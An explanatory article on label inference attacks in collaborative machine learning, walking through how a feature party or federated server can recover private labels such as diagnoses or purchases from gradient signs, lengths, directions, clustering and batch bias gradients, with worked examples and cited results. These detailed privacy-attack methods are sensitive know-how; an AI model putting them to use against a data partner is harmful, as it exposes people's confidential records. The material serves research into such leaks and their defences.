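# Label Inference Attacks in Collaborative Machine Learning

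## How parties train a model together while one of them holds the labels

In a label inference attack, one participant in a joint machine-learning project tries to work out the labels that another participant keeps private. A label is the answer that a model learns to predict, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a person who saw an advertisement later bought the product. Organisations enter such projects because each holds only part of the useful data, and the law or commercial caution stops them from pooling it. Each party therefore keeps its records on its own machines and exchanges only by-products of training, but these depend on the labels, which makes the attack possible.

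Fu, Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*. Hospital A has CT scans and knows which patients have lung cancer. Hospital B has MRI scans of the same patients. A model that used both kinds of scan would predict better than a model that used one, but neither hospital may give its files to the other. In vertical federated learning, they train a model together while each keeps its own data, in effect different columns of one table. Hospital A is the label party (often called the active party) and hospital B is a feature party (a passive party). The attacker is usually the feature party, here B, which contributes scans and should learn nothing about who has cancer.

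An institution's type does not determine its role. *Privacy-preserving dataset combination and Lasso regression for healthcare predictions* (van Egmond, Spini and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch project in which the hospital Erasmus MC held lifestyle data, such as smoking and exercise, and the insurer Achmea held claims data, including the number of days each person had spent in hospital. The aim was to predict those days, so the insurer was the label party.

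That project ran on synthetic data, and medical examples are often demonstrations of this kind. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Health Insurance Fraud Detection Using Vertical Federated Learning* (K R, Paramarthalingam and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital and an insurer by splitting a public dataset in two. The working systems are mostly in credit and advertising. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) reports that WeBank, a Chinese online bank, builds risk models of its business customers with an invoice agency. In advertising, *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) lists ByteDance, with a system named Fedlearner, and Tencent, which trains models jointly with advertisers. In such deals, the feature party usually wants money for its data, and the label party owns the finished model. Fu and colleagues point out that a dishonest feature party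 could sell stolen labels or use them to start a rival business.

### Matching the records

Before training, the two hospitals must match their patient lists so that row 17 refers to the same person in both. The standard tool is private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that finds the identifiers two parties have in common without exposing the rest. Applying a public hash function to the identifiers doesn't protect phone numbers, because the other side can hash every possible number and compare the results. In one common fix, each party also raises the hashed values to a secret power.

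Suppose a patient's identifier becomes the number 4, and hospitals A and B keep only remainders after division by 23. A raises 4 to its secret power 3 and gets 18, then B raises 18 to its own secret power 5 and gets 3. B also raises its own copy of the identifier, 4, to the power 5 and gets 12, then A raises 12 to the power 3 and also gets 3. The order of the powers makes no difference, so the hospitals can find the patients they share by comparing the final numbers. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work back from a number like 18 to the identifier.

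Afterwards both parties know which patients they share. This is already a leak, since a bank or hospital may have no right to disclose who its clients are, as *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) points out. The consequence for label inference is worse, because each training message concerns a known list of people, so the feature party can attach whatever it learns to a name. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main reasons why vertical training leaks more than other forms of joint training.

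Sun and colleagues hide the overlap by training on the union of the two lists instead of the intersection. The label party supplies a made-up negative label for anyone it has no record of. Hospital B would still recognise its own patients, but it could not tell whether the label behind a given message was genuine. Liu, Kang and colleagues note that the method suits only two-class problems in which one class is rare, and that it adds computation. Van Egmond and colleagues hide the overlap from both parties with the help of a third organisation.

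Matching may also be harder than the attack papers assume. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that very few systems have reached real deployment. Its authors sampled databases from a corpus extracted from Wikidata and treated each one as a party. Only 0.2% of the potentially useful pairs matched record for record, and another 3.5% matched in part. The 0.2% is not a good estimate for commerce, because Wikidata tables are a poor stand-in for the customer lists of a bank and a shop, which often share phone numbers. But it suggests that the clean, fully aligned datasets in most experiments are the easy case.

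### One round of training

Each hospital runs a neural network on its own scans, its bottom model. One round then goes as follows.

1. The label party picks a batch of patients, say 64, and both hospitals look up their records.
2. Hospital B puts each MRI scan x through its bottom model f, which has adjustable weights θ, and gets an embedding z = f(x; θ), a list of numbers that stands in for the scan. It sends the 64 embeddings to A.
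3. Hospital A combines them with the output of its own bottom model and arrives at a logit for each patient, a raw score that it converts into a probability of cancer. It compares the probabilities with the true labels and computes the loss, a single number that is larger the worse the predictions are.
4. A works out the gradient of the loss L with respect to B's embeddings, ∂L/∂z, which states how the loss would change if each number in each embedding rose slightly. It sends B this gradient, a table with one row per patient and one column per number in the embedding.
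5. B combines each row with the slope of its own model, ∂z/∂θ, and adds up the results over the 64 patients. This gives the gradient for its weights. It moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and A does the same with its own.

The parties repeat this until the loss stops falling. B never sends scans or receives labels. When training ends, each party keeps its bottom model, and a prediction for a new patient requires both models. B therefore keeps a network that it has trained, using A's gradients, to help predict A's labels.

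### With a top model or without one

The label party can combine the parties' outputs in two ways, and the choice greatly affects what leaks. In the simpler design, each bottom model outputs one logit per class, and the label party adds up the logits for each class. If B's network gives a patient 0.9 for cancer and A's gives −0.5, the joint logit is 0.4. In the other design, the label party feeds the embeddings into a further network of its own, the top model, and trains that too. The bottom and top models then amount to one neural network divided at the cut layer, with embeddings crossing the cut in one direction and gradients in the other. Researchers call this split learning. In *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Lou and colleagues treat the basic form of split learning as vertical training with two parties.

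Papers use the name "aggVFL" for different designs. Liu, Kang and colleagues use it for training without a trainable top model and "splitVFL" for training with one, and *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) does the same. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) uses "aggVFL" for designs where the label party has no features of its own, and its label party does train a top model. *LEA*'s statement that an attacker can read labels with up to 100% accuracy in AggVFL is therefore true of summed outputs but does not carry over to the setup in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks*. Readers can tell which kind of design a paper means by checking whether the label party trains a top model.

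### Where the label enters the gradient

Nearly everything an attacker can do with gradients rests on one short calculation. Take a patient for whom the parties have produced the logits s₁, s₂ and so on, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/S, where S is the sum of exp(s) over all the classes. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class t:

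L = −log pₜ = −sₜ + log S

Now raise one logit sⱼ slightly. The term log S grows at the rate exp(sⱼ)/S, which is just pⱼ. The term −sₜ falls at the rate 1 if j is the true class and otherwise stays put. With yⱼ = 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, this gives

∂L/∂sⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

The residual for each class is the predicted probability minus the true label. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second class is the true one, the residuals are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, negative only for the true class.

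With two classes there is a single logit s, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The loss is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), and p itself changes with s at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying out:

dL/ds = [−y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) = −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y

For the patient whose joint logit is 0.4, p is 0.60. The residual is −0.40 if she has cancer and 0.60 if she does not.

Without a top model, the joint logit is the sum of the parties' logits, so the gradient for B's share is the residual. If A averages the loss over the batch, every row is divided by the batch size. In their version of this derivation, Fu and colleagues put only the attacker's logits inside the softmax. The probabilities should come from the summed logits, but the signs, on which their argument depends, are the same either way.

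With a top model, the chain rule adds a factor, and B receives (p − y) × ∂s/∂z. Suppose the top model is a single linear layer that multiplies the two numbers in B's embedding by 2 and −1. Then B receives (−0.8, 0.4) for the patient if she has cancer and (1.2, −0.6) if she does not. B does not know the weights 2 and −1, so it cannot simply divide them out, but the gradients for the two labels still point in opposite directions.

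### When every party has labels

Horizontal federated learning divides the table by rows instead of columns. Two hospitals in different cities run the same tests on different patients, and each knows its own patients' diagnoses. Each trains a complete copy of the model and sends its updated weights or gradients to a server, which averages them and returns the result. Since each hospital already has its own labels, the party trying to infer labels is usually the server, which sees each hospital's update before averaging. Yu and colleagues point out that another participant sees only a model averaged over several contributors.

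This kind of update sums over many patients, and the server has no list of who they are. The server can most readily hope to recover how many times each label appears in a batch, without names. Label inference is also possible in horizontal training, because its updates contain the residual too, so Liu, Lou and colleagues are too narrow in calling the attack specific to vertical training. Earlier work on the horizontal case gave Fu and colleagues their idea of reading labels from gradient signs.

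### What the attacker knows and wants

Hospital B always has its own features, its bottom model at every stage of training and the list of matched patients. It never sees the top model or A's scans. Papers differ in what else they assume B has, and readers need to know those assumptions to interpret a result.

The number of classes is the easiest extra information for an attacker to obtain. Jiang and colleagues argue that a partner must be told what the task is to take part, and their attacker needs no known labels. Class frequencies are often public or easy to guess. Sun and colleagues give the share of positive records as 25% in Criteo and 17% in Avazu, two public advertising datasets. The most valuable extra information is a handful of known labels. Fu and colleagues allow their attacker 40 labelled images on a task with 50,000 training records, and suggest that a company could buy such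 labels from its employees. This seems plausible for purchase records, but less so for confirmed cancer diagnoses.

The attacker may want the labels of the training records or of people who were never in the training set. Gradients can reveal only the training labels, because they stop when training ends. A trained bottom model can be used to infer both kinds of label, for anyone whose features B holds. Fu and colleagues add that labels inferred from gradients can be used as the known examples in an attack that uses the model.

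Most of this literature assumes an honest-but-curious attacker, which follows the agreed procedure and studies what it receives. The label party has nothing to detect, since an innocent partner would send the same messages. An active attacker deviates from the procedure, for instance by altering its own training so that the joint model relies more on its features. It has to avoid hurting the joint model's accuracy, or the label party may notice.

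Encryption changes what arrives. Liu, Kang and colleagues rank training protocols by how much they conceal:

| What cryptography conceals | What the feature party still sees in the clear |
|---|---|
| Nothing | One gradient row per record, and its own model throughout |
| The messages between parties | The gradient of its own weights, summed over the batch |
| The whole of training | Its own trained bottom model |
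| Training and the trained models | Final predictions only |

Of the ten label inference attacks catalogued, three need per-record gradients, three use gradients summed over a batch, three use only the trained model, and one assumes the attacker can access the top model.

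## Labels read from a gradient sent for each record

The three attacks in that catalogue that use per-record gradients are also the simplest. The attacker trains nothing and computes very little. It works out each record's label from the sign, length or direction of the gradient row that the label party sends back.

### Why the label party cannot average the rows

Hospital A cannot average or shuffle the 64 rows before sending them, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*. Each row is the gradient for a different patient's embedding, and hospital B has to multiply it by the slope of its own model at that patient's scan, so it needs the rows separate and in order.

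Suppose B's model is a single weight w, so that z = w × x, and the batch has two patients with x = 2 and x = 5. The rows are 0.6 and −0.4. The correct gradient for w is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so B should raise w. If A sends the average, 0.1, for both patients, B gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7 and lowers w. If A swaps the rows, B gets −0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 2.2, an even larger error. Hospital A can't compute the sum itself, because it would need B's scans. The two could compute it together under encryption, and B would then see only the total. Without encryption, B needs a separate row for each patient, and it knows which patient each row belongs to.

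### The sign gives the class when there is no top model

If the label party only adds up the parties' logits, each row of the gradient is the residual. Say the hospitals are sorting patients into three diagnoses. For one patient, B's model gives the logits (0.5, 1.5, 0) and A's gives (1.5, −0.5, 0). The joint logits are (2, 1, 0), as in the earlier example, so if the patient has the second diagnosis, A sends back (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). B only needs to find the negative entry, which always marks the true class. This works even when the model favours the wrong diagnosis, as it does here, so B can read labels from the first batch and has the label of every training record after one pass through the data. Some label parties multiply the loss by a weight for each class to make up for rare classes. Fu and colleagues, who call this attack direct label inference, point out that these weights are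 positive and so don't change the signs.

In general, if party k contributes the logit sᵢᵏ for class i, every party receives

gᵢ = exp(Σₖ sᵢᵏ) / Σⱼ exp(Σₖ sⱼᵏ) − yᵢ

where Σₖ adds up the logits of all the parties. In the example, Fu and colleagues' version, which leaves out the other parties' logits, would give (0.231, −0.371, 0.140). The signs agree, but the correct formula shows that B learns more than the label. B can add 1 to the negative entry and get the joint probabilities back. The logarithm of 0.665/0.090 is 2, which is the gap between the joint logits for the first and third diagnoses. B's own gap was 0.5, so A's must have been 1.5. In this way B also finds out how strongly A's scans pointed to each diagnosis compared with the others. With more than two parties, it would get the combined view of all its partners.

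Under this formula, adding feature parties also does not reduce what each one sees. Every feature party gets the same row, so a project with five feature parties has five possible attackers.

Fu and colleagues tested the rule on six datasets: three collections of small photographs, questions from Yahoo Answers, Criteo's advertising records and images of breast tissue. It recovered every training label in all six, including the photographs with 100 classes. These results and the algebra contradict the claim by Liu, Xu and colleagues that the attack is generally restricted to two-class tasks.

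The sign attack works only if the attacker receives gradients for bare logits, and a single extra layer prevents that. With the small top model described earlier, the rows for both labels have one positive and one negative entry, and B doesn't know which pattern goes with which label. Joint logistic regression has no top model, so *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) tests the sign attack only on logistic regression, and uses attacks based on gradient length and direction for networks with a top model.

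### Measuring a leak with leak AUC

Those two attacks come from Li and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance. Their running example is a media platform that shows a company's advertisements. The platform, which is the feature party, knows what its users watch and read, and the company knows which of them later made a purchase. For each user, the platform receives a row g.

Li and colleagues let the platform turn each row into a score r(g) by any method it likes. It then guesses "bought" for every user whose score is above some threshold t. At each threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of buyers who score above t, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-buyers who do. Lowering t from the top score to the bottom one traces a curve, and the leak AUC is the area under it:

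leak AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR)

This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen buyer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer. Suppose two buyers score 0.95 and 0.30, and three non-buyers score 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. There are six ways to pair a buyer with a non-buyer, and the buyer scores higher in five, so the leak AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means every buyer ranks above every non-buyer, and 0.5 means the score is useless. A value near 0 is as bad for the label party as a value near 1, because the attacker can reverse the ranking.

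Researchers can compute the leak AUC without choosing a threshold. A real attacker still has to choose one, which is harder without a rough idea of how many buyers to expect. Li and colleagues compute the leak AUC separately for each batch. To summarize a whole training run, they take the 95th percentile over the batches instead of the mean, reasoning that labels shouldn't leak at any point in training.

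The measure covers only one gradient per record, but the platform receives a new gradient for the same user in every pass through the data, and the label stays the same. Li and colleagues made five passes over the Criteo data and 1,000 over a set of skin images. They leave open whether an attacker could combine gradients from different passes. Doing so seems likely to help the attacker, especially where the label party has added noise to each gradient.

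### Longer gradients for the less predictable class

With two classes and a top model h, each row is the residual times ∇h, the gradient of h at that record's embedding. The row's length is therefore the absolute value of the residual times the length of ∇h. The norm attack scores each record by the length of its row.

Suppose a model has so far learned only that 5% of users buy, so it predicts p = 0.05 for everyone. The residual is −0.95 for a buyer and 0.05 for everyone else. If the slopes are equally long, a buyer's row is 19 times as long as anyone else's, so the slopes would have to vary a great deal to hide the difference. When a model predicts the overall positive rate for every record in this way, the ratio is about 5 if 17% of records are positive, as in the Avazu advertising data, and 3 at Criteo's 25%. At 50% the ratio is 1, and row length can't be used to infer the label.

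A better model doesn't necessarily close the gap. Li and colleagues argue that in advertising, positives are inherently harder to predict. People with no interest in a product never buy it, so the model can confidently predict that they won't. Interested people buy only some of the time, depending on their time and money, so the model can't predict a purchase with confidence.

Li and colleagues give a toy example in which half of the records are positive. All the positives look alike, a tenth of the negatives look just like them, and the rest of the negatives look different. The best possible model gives each record in the mixed group a probability of 10/11 and every other record 0. Each positive then has a residual of size 1/11, while nine tenths of the negatives have a residual of 0. They conclude that the attack needs a model that is less confident about positives than about negatives,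 and that rare positives are only one possible cause of this.

In the same toy example, the attack goes wrong at the top of the ranking. The negatives in the mixed group have a residual of 10/11, ten times as large as a positive's. If the slopes are equal, a positive outranks nine negatives in ten, so the leak AUC is 0.9. But the highest-ranked records are all negatives, so an attacker that picked out the longest rows would start with the people who looked most like buyers and didn't buy.

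Three things can defeat the norm attack:

- The model may be equally sure about both classes, either because it has learned nothing yet and gives everyone 0.5, or because it fits the training records almost perfectly.
- The negatives may be the harder class to predict. The ranking then comes out reversed, and the attacker has to know that it should reverse it back.
- The slopes may differ between the classes. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because the slope is not a function of the label. That is a little too quick, since the slope depends on the embedding, and training pushes the embeddings of the two classes apart.

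None of this prevented the leak on Criteo. Li and colleagues trained a network whose first layers belonged to the feature party, and examined the gradient rows after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 training steps. The slopes were similar in length for both classes, the residuals were larger for positives, and the norm leak AUC was above 0.9 each time.

In *ExPLoit*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021) ran the norm attack on a different set of Criteo records, which show whether a click led to a purchase. They report high accuracy that rose in later passes, as the difference in gradient length became more pronounced. This is evidence, at least for advertising, against the worry that the difference disappears once a model is well trained. Accuracy is a weak measure here, though, because 90% of the records are negative, so always guessing "no purchase" would be 90% accurate.

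### Opposite directions for the two labels

The direction attack ignores length. The residual is negative for every positive record and positive for every negative one, so it flips the row for positives and leaves it as it is for negatives. For two records a and b, the cosine of the angle between their rows (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) is

cos(gₐ, g_b) = sign(pₐ − yₐ) × sign(p_b − y_b) × cos(∇hₐ, ∇h_b)

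If the slopes of the top model always lie within 90 degrees of each other, the last factor is positive. Two records of the same class then have a positive cosine, and two records of different classes a negative one. Three made-up users show how this works:

| User | Bought | p | Slope of the top model | Row the platform receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.05 | (2, 1) | (−1.90, −0.95) |
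| 2 | No | 0.05 | (1, 1) | (0.05, 0.05) |
| 3 | No | 0.30 | (1, 2) | (0.30, 0.60) |

The cosine is −0.95 between users 1 and 2, −0.80 between users 1 and 3, and 0.95 between users 2 and 3. The platform never sees the slopes or the probabilities, but it can tell that user 1's label differs from the other two.

The platform still has to work out which group bought, which is easier when buyers are rare. In a batch of 64 with four buyers, a buyer's row agrees in direction with only three of the other 63, while a non-buyer's row agrees with 59. So the platform can mark a user as a buyer whenever fewer than half of the other rows agree with that user's. It needs to know only which class is smaller, and Li and colleagues say that advertisers' conversion rates rarely exceed 30%. If the classes are balanced, this count fails, but the rows still fall into two groups, and a single known buyer would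 identify the buyers' group.

Li and colleagues tested a stronger attacker instead of this majority count. They gave it a randomly chosen positive row from each batch and scored every other row by its cosine with that one. The leak AUC was 1 at all five points they checked on Criteo, so the two classes separated completely. They chose the stronger attacker because a defence that stops it also stops the weaker one. A real platform would not be given a known positive in every batch, so it would have to use the majority count or carry over knowledge from earlier batches. That doesn't look difficult when positives are as rare as they are in advertising, but the AUC of 1 comes only from the test with a known positive.

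The weak point in the argument is the assumption about angles. Li and colleagues explain it by the activation functions, the simple functions that a network applies between layers. The common ones never decrease, so their slopes are never negative. But the slope of the whole top model also depends on its weights, which can be negative. For example, a top model could add the outputs of two hidden units, one that outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and one that does the same for −z. The sum is the absolute value of z, which has slope 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z, so two buyers with z on opposite sides of zero would get rows pointing in opposite directions. The assumption is safe for a top model with a single linear layer, where every record has the same slope. For deeper top models it needs to be checked, and it held on the Criteo model.

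The results on medical images were much the same. Li and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions, fewer than 2% of which showed cancer, and discarded negatives until cancers made up 10%. Both attacks had a leak AUC of about 1 throughout training.

They also scored the gradients at the feature party's first layer, which that party computes by passing the rows back through its own network, and these leaked the labels too. The gradient at a given layer is the same whichever party computes it. If the label party had taken over all but the first layer of that network, it would have sent these same gradients across the cut, and the labels would still have leaked.

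Language models show the same pattern. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024) describes an experiment in which DeBERTa-v2-XXL, a large language model, learned to tell positive from negative sentences in a standard sentiment dataset. When plotted along their two main directions of variation, the gradient rows grouped by label so clearly that a standard clustering method would reveal which sentences share a label. The attacker would then only need to find out which group is positive. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the risk of label leakage is greater for large language models than for other networks.

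### More than two classes

Surveys from Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) to Jiang and colleagues (March 2026) list the norm and direction attacks as methods for two classes only. With ten classes, the residual is a list of ten numbers. If the top model is one linear layer with weights W, a record's gradient row is that list multiplied by W, so a single sign no longer decides its direction. Liu and Lyu (2022) argue in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* that rows of the same class should still resemble each other.

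For example, with three classes, the model gives each class a probability of about 1/3 early in training. A record of class 1 then has the residual (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a record of class 2 has (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). Two records of the same class have a cosine of 1, and two of different classes have a cosine of −0.5. With ten equally likely classes, the cosine between different classes is −0.11, still far from 1. Liu and Lyu treat the angle between two rows as if it were the angle between the two residuals. This is exact only if W preserves angles, so their argument makes the attack plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

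Liu and Lyu's attack scales every row to length 1 and groups the rows by k-means clustering. K-means starts with one centre per class, assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until nothing changes. The attack starts each centre at the row of one record whose label the attacker knows, so each group has a label from the start.

With the cut at the last layer, this recovered every training label in six image datasets, one of which had 100 classes. They then moved the cut to just behind the input layer, which they regard as the worst case for the attacker:

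| Dataset | Classes | Attack accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 0.999 | 0.099 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 0.995 | 0.099 |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | 0.990 | 0.497 |
| Histopathologic Cancer Detection | 2 | 0.964 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 0.745 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 0.221 | 0.009 |

Liu, Xu and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. Their study was mainly about attacks on the trained bottom model, but they also tried both kinds of gradient attack. The sign rule was "virtually unaffected" by the changes they made to the task. Clustering the gradients gave very low accuracy even with two parties and MNIST, sometimes below random guessing, and it made little difference whether the attacker clustered early in training or at the end. They say this agrees with earlier work by some of the same people.

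The residuals give a reason to expect the attack to work less well late in training. Once the model is nearly always right, a residual mostly reflects which wrong class the model gives a little probability to. Suppose one record of class 1 has the probabilities (0.98, 0.02, 0) and another has (0.98, 0, 0.02). Their residuals are (−0.02, 0.02, 0) and (−0.02, 0, 0.02), with a cosine of 0.5. A record of class 2 with the probabilities (0, 0.98, 0.02) has the residual (0, −0.02, 0.02). Its cosine with the second class 1 record is also 0.5, so the attacker can't tell which pair shares a class. Liu and Lyu saw a milder version of this, with the attack's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 fluctuating in later passes, and they advise attacking early.

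This doesn't explain why Liu, Xu and colleagues also got poor results early in training. Differences in how the two groups scaled the rows or assigned labels to the clusters might explain this, but Liu, Xu and colleagues report no figures for either gradient attack that would help to decide. Until someone runs both versions in the same set-up, a label party with ten classes would be wise to plan for Liu and Lyu's result, because they give numbers for every dataset.

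## Labels counted from gradients summed over a batch

In horizontal federated learning, each hospital averages the gradient over a batch of its own patients and sends the server only the average. Averaging hides which patient has which diagnosis, but the server can often work out how many patients have each one.

### Counting with the bias gradient

The last layer of a classifier turns a record's embedding a into one logit per class, zⱼ = wⱼ·a + bⱼ. The weights wⱼ and the single number bⱼ, called the bias, belong to class j. Raising the bias raises the logit by the same amount, so for one record the gradient for the bias is the residual pⱼ − yⱼ. The average over a batch of B records is

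gⱼ = p̄ⱼ − nⱼ/B

where p̄ⱼ is the average probability that the model gave to class j and nⱼ is the number of records in that class. Solving for the count gives

nⱼ = B × (p̄ⱼ − gⱼ)

The server receives gⱼ and usually knows B, because it chooses the training settings. The only unknown is p̄ⱼ, which the server can guess if the model is untrained. With random weights and four classes, each probability is close to 1/4.

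Suppose a hospital runs a batch of eight patients through an untrained four-class model that gives each class probability 0.25, and sends the server the bias gradient (−0.25, 0.125, 0, 0.125). The server computes 8 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 4 patients in the first class, 8 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 1 in the second, 8 × 0.25 = 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. There are 840 ways to assign these labels to the eight patients, and all of them produce the same bias gradient, so the server can't tell from it which patient has which label.

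The server would have learned much less from the signs alone. All four classes are in the batch, but only the first has a negative entry, because an entry is negative only when the class's share of the batch exceeds the average probability the model gave it.

The server can also avoid guessing p̄ⱼ, because it chooses the starting weights. If it sets the last layer's weights to zero, the embedding drops out of the formula, and every record gets the same probabilities, which depend only on the biases. Ramakrishna and Dán (2022), in *Inferring Class-Label Distribution in Federated Learning*, prove that the server then gets the exact class shares, provided that the hospital takes a single step on all its records at once. In their tests on four datasets, the error was no larger than numerical rounding. A hospital that inspected the weights could notice that the last layer's were all zero.

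### From one record to a batch without repeats

Early work on this problem mainly aimed to reconstruct images, with recovering the labels as a first step. Deep Leakage from Gradients, an attack from 2019, adjusted made-up images and labels together until their gradients matched the real ones, but it often settled on the wrong label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that for a single record the label can be found without a search, because the one negative entry identifies it with certainty.

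*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) extended this to batches with a method called GradInversion. It uses the gradient for the last layer's weights, which has a row for each class. For one record, that row is the class's residual times the embedding. Embeddings that come out of a ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, are never negative, so a negative number in a row means that the batch contains that class. A row's sum can be positive even when some of its numbers are negative, so GradInversion uses the lowest number in each row instead of the sum. For a batch of K images, it infers that the labels are the K classes with the lowest values.

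They tested this on 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and compared it with Zhao and colleagues' rule, extended to batches by summing each row. They used only batches with no repeated categories. The last column below gives the chance that a random batch qualifies, if all categories are equally common.

| Batch size | Adding up each row | Lowest number in each row | Chance of no repeats |
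|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.9% | 99.6% | 97% |
| 32 | 89.9% | 99.3% | 61% |
| 64 | 84.5% | 98.8% | 13% |
| 96 | 80.5% | 97.9% | 1% |

Yin and colleagues say the condition that no label repeats in a batch generally holds when the batch is much smaller than the number of classes. That is true for eight images, but hardly any random batch of 96 meets it. With two diagnoses, every batch of three or more patients contains a repeat, so the method can't be used.

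The accuracies also seem to depend heavily on the set-up. *AFGI* (2024) compares label-recovery rules on its own choice of batches. At a batch size of 2, its proposed rule reached 98.9%, with GradInversion more than 11% behind. The proposed rule fell to about 79% at a batch size of 64.

### Allowing repeated labels

*Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) removed the no-repeats condition, and so did Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*. The second method rests on a straight line. In an untrained model, the gradient for class i is roughly

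gᵢ = nᵢ × m + sᵢ

where m, the impact, is the change that one more record of the class makes, and sᵢ, the offset, is what the gradient would be with no records of that class. For the bias gradient in the four-class example, m is −1/8 and every offset is 0.25.

The attack first lists each class with a negative gradient once, since those classes are certain to be present, and subtracts one impact from each of their gradients. It then subtracts the offsets and repeatedly lists the class with the lowest value, subtracting one impact each time, until it has as many labels as records. In the example, the first step lists only the first class and raises its value from −0.25 to −0.125. Subtracting the offsets leaves (−0.375, −0.125, −0.25, −0.125). Seven more picks bring every value to zero, and the counts are again 4, 1, 2 and 1.

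Wainakh and colleagues tested three attackers. The first saw only the gradients. The second also had the model and fed it blank or random images to estimate m and s. The third had real sample images of each class. The targets were small image networks with random weights, trained on batches of 1 to 128 images. Half of each batch came from one class, a quarter came from another, and the rest were random. After a single training step, the attacker with sample images got more than 98% of the labels right at every batch size. The other two mostly got more than 75% right.

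The attacker that saw only gradients scored lowest, about 75%, on celebrity photographs sorted into five hair colours, and above 96% with 100 classes. This makes sense because the attacker treats the offset as zero, while the true offset is about 1/5 of a record's full effect with five classes and only 1/100 with 100 classes.

Accuracy on label counts needs a baseline, because someone guessing without gradients also gets some labels right. In a large ten-class batch built as in these tests, the two common classes make up 52.5% and 27.5% of the labels, and the other eight make up 2.5% each. Assuming that all classes are equally common gets 10 + 10 + 8 × 2.5 = 40% of the labels right. Wainakh and colleagues report the same 40% for random guessing when each user trains on ten batches before sharing. In that setting, their attackers got between 55% and 90% right on untrained models, which is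 clearly above the baseline but far from exact. The researchers also attacked a model that had reached about 93% accuracy on handwritten digits, using batches of eight and a single step. Two of the three attackers still got over 60% of the labels right, compared with about 32% for guessing.

### Trained models and several local steps

Counting labels is harder for the server when the model is trained, because the model gives records of different classes different probabilities. Suppose a model classifies patients as sick or healthy, and on average gives healthy patients a 0.1 probability of being sick and sick patients 0.7. In a batch of eight with two sick patients, the average probability is (6 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7)/8 = 0.25. The share of sick patients is also 0.25, so the gradient is 0. A server that assumed an untrained model, with p̄ = 0.5, would conclude that four patients were sick.

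Ma and colleagues (2023) estimated the probabilities from the update itself. The server divides a class's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives a kind of average embedding for the batch. It then passes this embedding through the last layer to get estimated probabilities and solves for the label counts. This works well when all records get similar probabilities, as they do in an untrained model.

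Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, dropped the requirement that the probabilities be similar. Their method, RLU, needs a small set of labelled sample records. The server runs them through the current model and estimates, for each true class, how much probability the model wrongly gives to each other class. In the example, these numbers are 0.1 for healthy patients and 0.3 for sick ones. With n sick patients, the gradient should then be (0.1 × (8 − n) − 0.3 × n)/8, which is 0 only when n = 2. With more classes, the server looks for the class shares that best reproduce the whole bias gradient.

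A hospital usually takes several training steps before it sends anything, so the server sees only the total change, but it knows the model before the first step and after the last one. RLU therefore guesses the label counts, simulates how the model's probabilities would have moved between those two points, compares the simulated end point with the real one, and corrects the guess. Five rounds of correction were enough.

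Chen and Vikalo compared RLU with the three other methods that can handle repeated labels, and gave two of them the same sample records. These are the shares of labels recovered from untrained networks on CIFAR-10:

| Method | One local epoch | Ten local epochs | Ten epochs, very uneven class shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wainakh and colleagues, with sample records | 98.1% | 87.5% | 76.6% |
| *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, with sample records | 98.2% | 86.6% | 74.7% |
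| Ma and colleagues | 97.9% | 71.7% | 44.9% |
| RLU | 100% | 94.6% | 96.1% |

In the paper's formulas, each "epoch" is one batch. A real epoch covers all of a hospital's records and may contain hundreds of batches, so the ten-epoch column represents less local training than federated systems do in practice.

The activation function also matters. On photographs of house numbers, Wainakh and colleagues' method recovered 98% of labels from a network with ReLU and 6% from one with tanh, a function that can output negative numbers. RLU uses the biases, which the embedding doesn't multiply, and recovered every label from both networks. It depends on sample records, but cutting them from 100 to five per class lowered its accuracy by at most 3.1 points.

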